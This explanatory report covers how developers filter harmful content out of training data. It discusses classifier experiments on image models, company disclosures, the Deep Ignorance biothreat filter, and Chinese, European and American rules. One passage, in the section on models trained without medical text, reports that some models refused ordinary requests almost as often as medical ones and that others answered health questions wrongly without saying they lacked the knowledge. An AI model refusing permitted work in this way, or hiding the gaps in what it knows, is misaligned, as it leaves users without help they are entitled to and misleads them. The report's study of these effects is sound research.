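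LlavaGuard also judged 10,000 images from each model, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. The last column shows the results after further training on a small set of attractive, safe images.

| Unsafe training images | Size of collection | Unsafe outputs | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% | 29.9% |
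| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 30.2% |

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, a model trained on the full collection produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, and one trained on a collection of one million produced 26.2%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller collection also trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. To check whether repetition was responsible, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. The rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

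### Do filter misses explain the remainder?

A pool labeled 0% unsafe may still contain unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained new models on pools that three other classifiers had also checked, and on real photographs.

| Training pool | Size | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
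| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

At least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original pool, which the team considers far too little to explain the unsafe outputs. It could explain some of them, because an unsafe share of 1.2% added four percentage points in the main experiment. Missed images might therefore account for the three points that the stricter filter removed, but hardly for the remaining 13.6%. Even the three points are uncertain, since repeated tests of the 0% condition gave results between 11.4% and 20.1%.

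LlavaGuard filtered the training pool and classified the outputs by the same standard, so it would probably have removed images similar to the outputs it flagged. This is stronger evidence that the filter's misses were not the main cause.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can compose unsafe images from individually safe ones. Part of this ability comes from the text encoder, the separately trained component that converts prompts into numbers. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the rate for the 0% pool fell to 9.6%.

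False positives may explain some of the rest. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were probably still crude, LlavaGuard flagged about a third of the outputs from both the 0% and 1.2% models, so it may mistake some malformed pictures for unsafe ones. The four classifiers' estimates for the finished 0% model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

Fine-tuning raised the 0% model's rate by 8.7 points, although all four classifiers had judged the new images safe. The original run repeated about 3,100 images some 1,600 times, which might have damaged the model, but a run one-twentieth as long produced the same increase. The team suggests that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. Maini and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety in language models after training on harmless mathematics data. However, the 0% model was the safest both before and after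 fine-tuning.

The results partly support OpenAI's choice of categories. Between the 0% and 9.6% models, nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1. Weapons rose by only 0.8 points, although they made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection. A model may need examples of nudity to draw it convincingly, but it can presumably learn what a gun looks like from pictures that LlavaGuard classifies as safe.

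Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss in image quality from filtering. They compared the outputs with real pictures, with the prompts and with people's preferences. None of these measures directly counts how often women appear, so they could easily miss the side effect that OpenAI found.

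## What model developers say they remove

OpenAI described its DALL·E 2 filter in some detail. Most developers of language models publish much less about theirs, and some publish nothing.

### Eight strategies in 55 reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models before testing their seven filters. They chose the models mainly from six public leaderboards and searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate". They found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus or dealing with it later.

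| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collects pages that people have recommended, for example on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Keeps pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen, OLMo |
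| Rules | Removes text that matches a word list or other rule | T5, Falcon |
| Address list | Removes pages from blocked sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose sites or label data | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applies the company's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The top three strategies mainly select good text, and any abuse they remove is a by-product. The survey's table has 37 entries, because it usually lists only the latest model in a family. Only 13 use any of the other five strategies. The survey found no strategy for another ten, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

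A developer may have used a filter without mentioning it in its report. Two of the ten models, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their creators had no pretraining corpus to filter. The survey lists DeepMind's Gopher only under quality filters, but according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), DeepMind also filtered Gopher's data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly removes pornography.

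A developer's silence about filtering is hard to interpret. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in *Dolma* that they knew "next to nothing" about the data behind the 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* cited the Claude 4 system card as one of several company documents that mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. Anthropic may have started filtering between those dates, or it may have filtered earlier without mentioning it.

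Stranisci and Hardmeier also report that developers now disclose less about filtering. In their account, the developers of early models such as BERT ignored harmful content, a later group published both their methods and their results, and most developers now publish neither. This timeline is rough. Their example of the open period is C4, but Ai2 published that data, not Google. Stranisci and Hardmeier also don't count how many reports gave details in each year. But their examples of recent vagueness are convincing. In its report on the first Gemma model, Google says only that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers" to remove harmful or low-quality content.

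### Meta leaves toxic text in

Meta was unusually open about deciding not to filter. In *Llama 2* (2023), the company explains that it excluded certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals, but did no additional filtering. It gave three reasons:

- The model would be useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech.
- Heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people.
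- The model would need fewer examples to learn safe behavior in later training.

The experiments by Li and colleagues, described above, later gave some support to the third reason. Meta says it observed the same effect but gives no figures for it in its discussion of the pretraining data.

The second reason fits what Dodge and colleagues found in C4, but an unfiltered corpus isn't balanced either. In Llama 2's English data, 51% of the documents with pronouns such as "he", "she" or "they" contained a masculine pronoun and 28% a feminine one.

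Meta measured how much toxic text it had kept by running a version of HateBERT on a tenth of the corpus. The classifier scored each line, and Meta averaged the scores for each document. About 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or more, which Meta called a small amount.

The averaging makes this figure low. If the parenting thread from the first section has one line per post, and the abusive reply scores 1 while the other thirty posts score 0, the page scores 0.03, far below the cutoff. The 0.2% covers documents that are hateful throughout and leaves out most pages with an isolated insult. *What's In My Big Data?*, which counted a document as toxic if it contained even one toxic sentence, flagged 5.75% of C4. Meta had also trained its classifier on ToxiGen, a dataset about hate toward particular groups, so the 0.2% figure is little guide to the amount of pornography.

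Meta then tested how often the untuned models produced toxic text from ToxiGen prompts.

| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| MPT | 22.3% | 22.6% |
| Falcon | 14.5% | 23.4% |

Llama 2 did no better than its competitors, and Meta suggested that the lack of aggressive filtering might be why. The table is weak evidence for that. Falcon's developers filtered with rules and a list of web addresses, and their small model had the lowest toxicity rate, but their large one was about as toxic as the rest. The model families also differ in much more than filtering. Meta advised developers to use Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning, but it couldn't force people who downloaded the model to do this.

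Accounts of Llama 3's data filtering differ. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the results at a later stage. Rathi and Radford cite Meta's Llama 3 report as an example of basic data filtering for safety. Both could be right if Meta blocked some sites and only labeled toxic text from the others.

### Google and OpenAI refer to their own policies

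Google's report on Gemini says the company filtered out harmful content "based on our policies". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists such policies, which cover child sexual abuse, personal information that could cause harm, hate speech and harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google says it did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data.

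But these policies describe what a finished model shouldn't write, so they are a poor guide to what Google removed from the corpus. A model that should not recommend bleach as a cure for a disease may still need training data about people who drank it, so that it can warn others. If Google applied the medical policy literally to web pages, it would also have to decide what to do with old textbooks and with news reports that quote false claims. The report doesn't explain how Google adapted these policies to filter training documents.

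The equivalent passage in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny", but the only filtering it specifies is for personal information and other sensitive data. Google may still remove the content it removed for Gemma 3. Google reports that Gemma 4 rarely violated the company's policies in tests without separate safety filters. Those tests measure the combined effect of data filtering and later training, so they don't show how much the data filter contributed.

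OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company used its Moderation API, a service for checking text, and other safety classifiers to remove child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It adds that most of OpenAI's effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. The same tool may make different mistakes on web pages than on the short messages people usually moderate, as Perspective did, but the card's description of the filtering gives no error rates.

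In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions filtering only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters and cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset reduces how much a model learns from it but, unlike filtering, doesn't separate dangerous papers from harmless ones.

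OpenAI then trained gpt-oss-120b further on biology, as a well-funded attacker might. The model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. To learn how much the filter contributed to this result, OpenAI would have had to put an unfiltered copy through the same training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote when announcing its paper *Deep Ignorance* that no model provider had published its filtering method, the amount removed, or a precise measure of the filter's effect on capabilities.

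### Apertus and Beam

Apertus is a language model from Swiss public institutions, released in September 2025. One of its filters removes pages based on their owners' wishes, regardless of content. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team checked which sites now block popular AI crawlers and also removed those sites from all older crawls. English lost more text than other languages.

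Even this simple rule was hard to apply. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that fetching current robots.txt files, along with similar crawling, produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. The Swiss supercomputing center risked having its addresses blocked, which would have disrupted other scientific work. The team started from FineWeb and FineWeb2, so its data also excluded the adult sites that Hugging Face had blocked.

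Beam, released in November 2026, is the first open model from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection removed "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information from the corpus. It says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's filter had little or no such detection. The passage does not define the removed content or give the amount removed or an error rate.

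The same report is much more precise about other filters. The table shows how much English web text was left after each step.

| Step | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 100.8 |
| After deduplication | 47.0 |
| After rule-based quality filters | 14.9 |
| After quality classifier | 6.7 |

Reflection also reports that its detector of blank and faded pages in scanned documents had 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall. It calculated that a widely used set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of its technical web text. The company therefore knows how to measure false positives, and did so where they would have meant losing useful code and mathematics.

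Reflection tested quality classifiers on a small set of pages designed to mislead them, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers from two public corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, scored 0.52 and 0.65, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. The test set was small and deliberately difficult, but the result suggests that quality filters may remove some good writing because of its subject.

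### Disclosures compared

The next table compares these disclosures with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. A dash means the developer's description of the filter omits that detail.

| Model | What was removed | Method | Amount removed | Error rate | Code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Sites with much personal information | Exclusion of certain sites | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Child abuse material, hate, violence, CBRN, personal data | Moderation API and classifiers | – | – | – |
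| Gemma 3 (2025) | Harmful content | – | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | GPT-4o's CBRN filters | About half of several biology datasets | – | – |
| Apertus (2025) | Sites that block AI crawlers | Current robots.txt files | Given for each dataset | – | Yes |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Personal and sensitive data | – | – | – | – |
| Beam (2026) | "Not safe for work" content, personal data | Automated filtering | – | – | – |
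| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | Text related to biological weapons | Word list and classifier | 8.4% of pretraining documents | Precision 44% to 58%, recall 98% | Yes |

None of the commercial developers gives an error rate for its safety filter. Readers can't tell whether "hateful content" in OpenAI's card includes news reports about hate, or how many sex education pages Reflection removed along with pornography.

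### From offensive language to dangerous knowledge

Google's engineers removed swear words from C4 because they expected offensive text to be useless for their tasks. OpenAI removed biology from the data for gpt-oss because a model might learn the subject well enough to help someone build a weapon. Developers have not completely shifted from removing offensive text to removing dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o's filters targeted both hate and weapons, and Beam's description still centers on sexual content and privacy.

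Filtering out insults and filtering out dangerous knowledge require different judgments. An insult can hurt anyone who reads it, and people disagree about what is insulting. Reading a paper on how a virus spreads through the air hurts nobody, and experts can probably agree on what the paper contains. But it can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker, so a filter can't remove the danger without removing the benefit. The training experiments also suggest that filtering works better against specific knowledge than against rudeness.

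### A fully described filter

*Deep Ignorance* describes its filter in enough detail for others to check it. The team started with a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers selected as related to biological threats. These papers are a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which is one reason the team could publish so much. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of them, then rechecked each term for relevance. The team kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labeled biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly".

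The team either removed documents with at least two of these terms or passed them to a classifier. For the main stage of pretraining, it removed all of them, 8.4% of the total. For a shorter final stage with more scientific text, it trained one model on data filtered with the list alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, and another on data filtered with the list and the classifier, which removed 5.0%.

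The list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents in the team's tests, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another. Its precision on web pages is probably lower, because between 36% and 43% of the documents in those sets were threat-related, a far higher share than on the web. To train the classifier, the team used Llama to label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it labeled 8,538 of them as threat-related. If that sample is representative and the labels are correct, the list's precision on web pages is only about 11%. The list removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million pretraining documents, so roughly 30 million of the removed documents were probably unrelated to biological threats.

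Even the classifier made surprising mistakes, partly because the team set a very low threshold to avoid missing anything. Random samples of what it removed include an article on a 2020 college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a question about protecting software from being copied. The first two probably contained words related to the pandemic.

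These mistakes did little visible damage. On threat-related questions, after the team removed those that could be guessed, the unfiltered model answered 43% correctly and the filtered models 34% to 35%, where random guessing would give 25%. General knowledge scores hardly changed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

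That conclusion may be right for biology, but it rests on standard benchmarks, which don't test knowledge of subjects such as canceled basketball tournaments. The paper warns that removing so much text could change a model in ways that benchmarks miss. If one kind of writer or subject appeared unusually often among the 30 million documents, average scores might not reveal it. Dodge and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in C4 by examining the removed pages.

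Better precision also wouldn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the team put a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer questions almost as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed.

### What a model without medicine writes

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge because their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. Their experiment shows what a user sees when filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge. Rathi works at Anthropic, but the paper does not describe how Anthropic filters Claude's data.

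Labeling single tokens is harder than labeling documents, since a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with a weaker response, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels to process the whole corpus with little computation. On educational web pages, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

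The filter targeted medical knowledge, and models trained on the filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams. The only real side effect was a small loss of biology knowledge. The researchers saw no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

The filtered models answered common health questions without indicating that they lacked medical knowledge. One model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another's linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. If a developer's filter for dangerous biology also removed ordinary writing about infections, patients could get similar answers.

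Developers can try to prevent this by training the model to refuse questions on the missing subject. That worked when the researchers had filtered single tokens, but models trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. *Deep Ignorance* filtered whole documents, so a developer who copies its method should check for this problem.

### Reasons for secrecy and disclosure

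EleutherAI says companies hide their data work because a good corpus is a competitive advantage and because details about it could help copyright holders sue.

Neither reason explains the gaps in the table very well. Quality filters are more useful to a competitor than toxicity filters because they improve a model's abilities, yet Reflection published detailed figures on its quality filters and none on its filter for sexual content. A copyright holder would learn very little from a statement that a developer removed 3% of documents as hateful and that 60% of a checked sample were actually hateful. Companies may not have measured these errors, or may prefer not to publish numbers that critics could use. Critics will attack a developer that publishes its definition of hate speech, both for removing too much and for removing too little.

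Security is a better reason to withhold some details. *Deep Ignorance* released its code and models but not the removed documents, because they would give an attacker ready-made texts for restoring the missing knowledge. This argument is strong for biological weapons and much weaker for insults and pornography, which anyone can find. It also doesn't apply to error rates, which the same team published.

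The case for disclosure is strongest for models that other people build on. A company that wants to detect hate speech needs to know whether its base model's training data included any, and a hospital needs to know whether a biology filter removed ordinary medical text. Neither can easily find this out by testing the finished model, because later training can hide what the model learned in pretraining. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes the developer missed, as happened with C4's word list.

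Public and nonprofit developers have fewer reasons for secrecy. EleutherAI says it has no need to hide its methods, and Coles and colleagues present Apertus's open data pipeline as a way to make research reproducible and show that the data complies with the rules. But companies can be open too. Meta disclosed that it had left toxic text in, how it had measured the amount and why it had left it in, which allowed outsiders to question all three.

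Without revealing their sources, companies could publish the share of documents removed in each category, the precision in a random sample of removed documents, and the number of harmful documents found in a sample of those kept. They could also compare error rates across languages and dialects, as Ai2 did for English dialects when it tested the *Dolma* classifier. For a corpus of billions of pages, checking a few thousand documents would cost very little compared with training the model.

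## China's content rules for training data, compared with European and American law

Most of the developers in the previous section decided for themselves what to remove. Companies that offer a model to the public in China follow a list of unwanted content that was drawn up under state authority, and a numerical limit on how much of that content a source may contain. The European Union and California instead ask developers to publicly describe their training data.

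### From banned outputs to banned training data

China's basic rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which it issued with six other regulators, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The measures prohibit services from generating violent, obscene or "false and harmful" content, among other things. They cover training data more briefly. Developers must prevent discrimination when they select the data, and Article 7(4) deals with its quality, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). The measures don't set a limit on unwanted text in that data.

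TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, set the limits in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. Most of them reappear in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But a company whose service could influence public opinion must file it with the regulator, and both documents support that process.

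Companies may assess themselves. Under TC260's document, people in three senior roles must sign the assessment report, and a company that fails a requirement must explain why. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated both texts, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely. Several of those companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, although Stranisci and Hardmeier found no filtering strategy for DeepSeek-V3.

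### Thirty-one risks and 10,000 keywords

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information | 200 per risk |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 100 per risk |
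| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | – |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | – |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical information | – |

The first four groups, with 29 risks, make up what the documents call "illegal and unhealthy information". American filters also target much of this, including pornography and hatred, but no filter described so far targets harm to the national image. In the introduction to its translation of a March 2024 draft of a companion standard on pretraining data, CSET says that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

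The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 terms, about 25 times as many as in the word list used for C4, and the company should update it every week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so each company decides which risks the other 7,500 terms cover. TC260 doesn't ask companies to publish their libraries, so outsiders can't audit them as Dodge and colleagues audited C4's list.

Keywords, classifiers and human checks are all permitted methods, and neither document requires a company to remove a page because of a single keyword match. A company that applied C4's one-match rule would remove harmless pages, as Google did. For example, if the keyword library contained the name of a square where a protest took place, the filter would also delete travel guides to the square.

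### A source at 4% and a source at 6%

Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a random sample of the source's content. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. The developer must check again after collection and may not train on a source that exceeds the limit.

Suppose two websites have a million pages each. On one, 4% of the pages are illegal or unhealthy. The developer may collect the whole site, including 40,000 bad pages that it then has to filter out. On the other, 6% are bad, so the developer has to refuse the whole site, which excludes 940,000 acceptable pages along with the 60,000 bad ones.

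A filter could have made both sites usable. With the 80% recall and 2% false positive rate from the first section's example, the results would be as follows.

| | Site at 4% | Site at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pages that remain | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Acceptable pages that remain | 940,800 | 921,200 |
| Share of bad pages after filtering | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Refusing the second site therefore discards about 77 acceptable pages for every bad page that the filter would have missed. The limit makes more sense if filters rarely recognize the kind of bad page involved, because the developer then can't count on catching 80% of them. The limit also saves computation, as lists of blocked addresses do.

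Whether data passes the 5% limit depends on what counts as a source, which under the 2025 standard can be a domain name, a data provider or an open dataset. For example, if nine of ten equal-sized sites have 1% bad pages and the tenth has 30%, the average is 3.9%, and the developer may use all ten as one dataset. If each domain is checked separately, the tenth site fails. The standard also doesn't specify whether the 5% applies to the number of pages or the amount of text, which could matter a good deal for a site with a few very long documents.

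### How reliable the samples are

The rule on sources doesn't set a sample size. The table shows how often chance alone would give the wrong answer for the two websites, assuming the checkers label every page correctly.

| Pages checked | Site at 4% refused | Site at 6% admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |

A developer who checks only 100 pages would admit the worse site almost half the time. A developer who wanted to use the site could also draw a new sample after a bad result, unless the records included the first attempt.

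The documents do set a sample size for the finished training data. People have to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. The 2025 standard requires this separately for text, images, audio and video. If *p* is the true share of bad items and *n* the number checked, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 4% of a corpus's items are bad, the share measured in a sample of 4,000 has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, so it will usually be within about 0.6 points of the true share. A corpus with 4.5% bad items would pass about 7% of the time, and one with 3.5% would fail about 4% of the time. The size of the corpus hardly affects these figures, so 4,000 items are enough to estimate the overall share even for billions of documents.

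A sample of 4,000 documents is too small to detect rare content reliably. If one document in 10,000 incites terrorism, the sample has a 67% chance of containing none, even though a corpus of a billion documents would contain 100,000.

Companies must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% must pass. Sampling error is negligible here, but the tool's own errors can decide whether a corpus passes, and the requirement favors tools that miss a lot. The first section's filter would fail a corpus in which 1% of documents are bad, because it would flag 2.8% of them all. A poor tool that catches 20% of bad documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable ones would pass a corpus in which 4% are bad, because it would flag 1.3% of the total. TC260 also says that classifiers are generally used both to filter training data and to assess the safety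 of outputs. If a company filters its training data and then checks it with the same tool, the check will find almost nothing. Welbl and colleagues' use of Perspective raised the same problem.

No requirement limits how much acceptable text a company removes from its training data, so a company could delete half of that text and still pass every check on the corpus. TC260 does set a limit for finished models, which may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 questions that they ought to answer, including questions about China's political system and history.

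### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 document bars developers from training on information that China blocks. Read literally, this would exclude Wikipedia, which China has blocked in all languages since 2019 and which many developers use as an example of good text. The section on training data in the 2025 standard has no such clause. It tells developers who use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The 2025 standard labels the list of risks "for reference", whereas the 2024 document made it binding. The change may matter little, because the 5% limit still depends on the list.

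The numerical limits seem to have stayed the same in 2026. In its November *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), the regulator still cited the 2023 measures as the basis for filing and counted 1,245 services filed by the end of October.

Other Chinese rules are also changing. Since July, measures for AI companions have banned outputs such as encouragement of suicide (Guo 2026, *New Rules on Human-like AI Services Take Effect*). A draft revision of China's general rules for internet services has a new section on AI, which covers labels for AI-generated content and responses to major safety risks (Yicai 2026). In late November, the National Data Administration published a draft with twelve measures on data, including support for paying for data and for using it lawfully in training (Gao 2026, *National Data Administration Plans to Improve Data Rules for AI Innovation*). Supplying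 developers with text is at least as much an aim of this draft as restricting what they can use.

### A corpus made under the regulator's guidance

One such supply is the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, whose version 4.0 came out on September 15, 2026, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan. The Cyber Security Association of China and the national computer emergency response center produced it under the central regulator's guidance, according to *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 and Two Other High-Quality Datasets Released*, published by the Shanghai internet regulator's account, Wangxin Shanghai (2026). *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 Released* (ITHome, 2026) lists Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu among the partners. Developers can get the data after registering and verifying their identity.

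The corpus contains 120 GB of data, too little to replace the web. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 120 GB of plain text would be about 40 billion characters. Even at one token per character, that is less than 0.2% of the 25 trillion tokens that Marin started with. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* describes a separate collection with a similar name that has 5.2 TB of Chinese web pages, more than 40 times as much.

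Wangxin Shanghai calls the data "trusted" and mentions strict processing, but doesn't say what the producers removed. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, raises the possibility that they filtered out ideologically suspect material, which seems likely given who supervised the work and what the national standard requires. Someone could test this by searching the corpus for subjects that Chinese censors are known to restrict and comparing the results with an unfiltered collection from the same websites.

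A supplied corpus saves small developers the work of filtering, but it also means many models could share the same omissions, as happened with C4.

### Europe asks for a description

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for these summaries. Developers use it to list their main data sources, including the most heavily used web domains, and to describe in general terms how they avoided or removed content illegal under EU law. They can mention methods such as keywords and classifiers without revealing trade secrets.

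The template has no equivalent of the 5% limit and doesn't require an error rate. A developer could probably answer the question about illegal content with a few vague sentences, like those in Google's Gemma reports. The template also doesn't require developers to delete any data. Duties to delete data come from other laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material, copyright and personal data.

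Supporters can point out that a public summary gives copyright holders and researchers a starting point while leaving developers free to choose their methods. Rights-holder organizations complained in 2025 that the Commission's measures were not enough to protect their work. For toxicity filtering, the lack of numbers is the greater weakness, because readers of the summary can't tell how carefully the data was filtered.

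### America limits the government

In the United States, the First Amendment protects much speech that toxicity filters remove. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court confirmed that speech demeaning people because of their race or religion is generally protected. A law ordering developers to delete hate speech from their training data would therefore probably be unconstitutional, although courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to training data.

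These limits apply to the government, not to companies. OpenAI may remove hateful text and Meta may keep it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. A developer could answer that it removed offensive material to make the model safer. The law doesn't require developers to say what they counted as offensive or how much they removed. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets.

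### Three kinds of text under three systems

The table shows how the rules apply to three kinds of material. The laws were mostly written for people who publish or possess such material, so it is sometimes unclear how they apply to a training corpus.

| Material | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | Not named, but probably covered | Often a crime to spread publicly | Generally protected |
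| Criticism of a government | Partly covered | Generally protected | Protected |
| Child sexual abuse material | Covered as pornography | A crime to possess | A crime to possess |

China's list doesn't mention the Holocaust, but denying it could count as ethnic hatred, discrimination or false information. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public denial of Nazi crimes when it is likely to incite violence or hatred, and some countries, including Germany, have broad bans. These laws target people who spread denial. German law exempts research and teaching, and a developer could make a similar argument for keeping examples to train a model to recognize and rebut denial. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument, particularly if the model repeated the denial to users. An American developer can legally keep or delete the same examples.

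A page accusing a mayor of wasting money would probably pass a filter based on China's list. A page calling for an end to one-party rule could count as inciting subversion, and a report on mistreatment of prisoners could count as harming the national image. The categories don't distinguish accurate criticism from false accusations. European and American law protects nearly all of this writing, though some European countries punish serious insults to politicians.

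All three systems treat child sexual abuse material as unwanted, but percentage limits are useless against it. Suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million in LAION-5B, so these images alone would not have put the collection anywhere near China's 5% limit. European and American criminal law allows no percentage, but it generally punishes only people who know what they possess, so developers have little legal incentive to search. Requiring them to compare training images with the hash lists of child-protection organizations would address this directly, and it wouldn't require agreement about politics or taste.

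### Who gets to see the results

China's rules require developers to remove certain content from training data, while the EU template and California's AB 2013 require them to publish a description of the data. Companies in China report their assessments to the regulator, but the public can look up little more than a model's name and filing number. The European and Californian descriptions are public but contain no measurements. Outsiders therefore can't find out a filter's error rate under any of the three systems unless the developer volunteers it.

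Chinese officials justify removing content by its effects on readers. In *Better Serving the Nation and Benefiting the People through Online Ecosystem Governance*, Zhuang (2026), who heads the Cyberspace Administration, argues that a foul online environment damages public morals and weakens social consensus, and that AI has made doubtful content much cheaper to produce. Zhuang says the agency's work now extends to data, algorithms and large models. People's Daily Online (2026), reporting on an alliance that builds corpora of "mainstream values", calls training data the fuel of AI and says its safety directly affects how AI develops. Developers may also prefer a published list with numerical limits to an unwritten standard.

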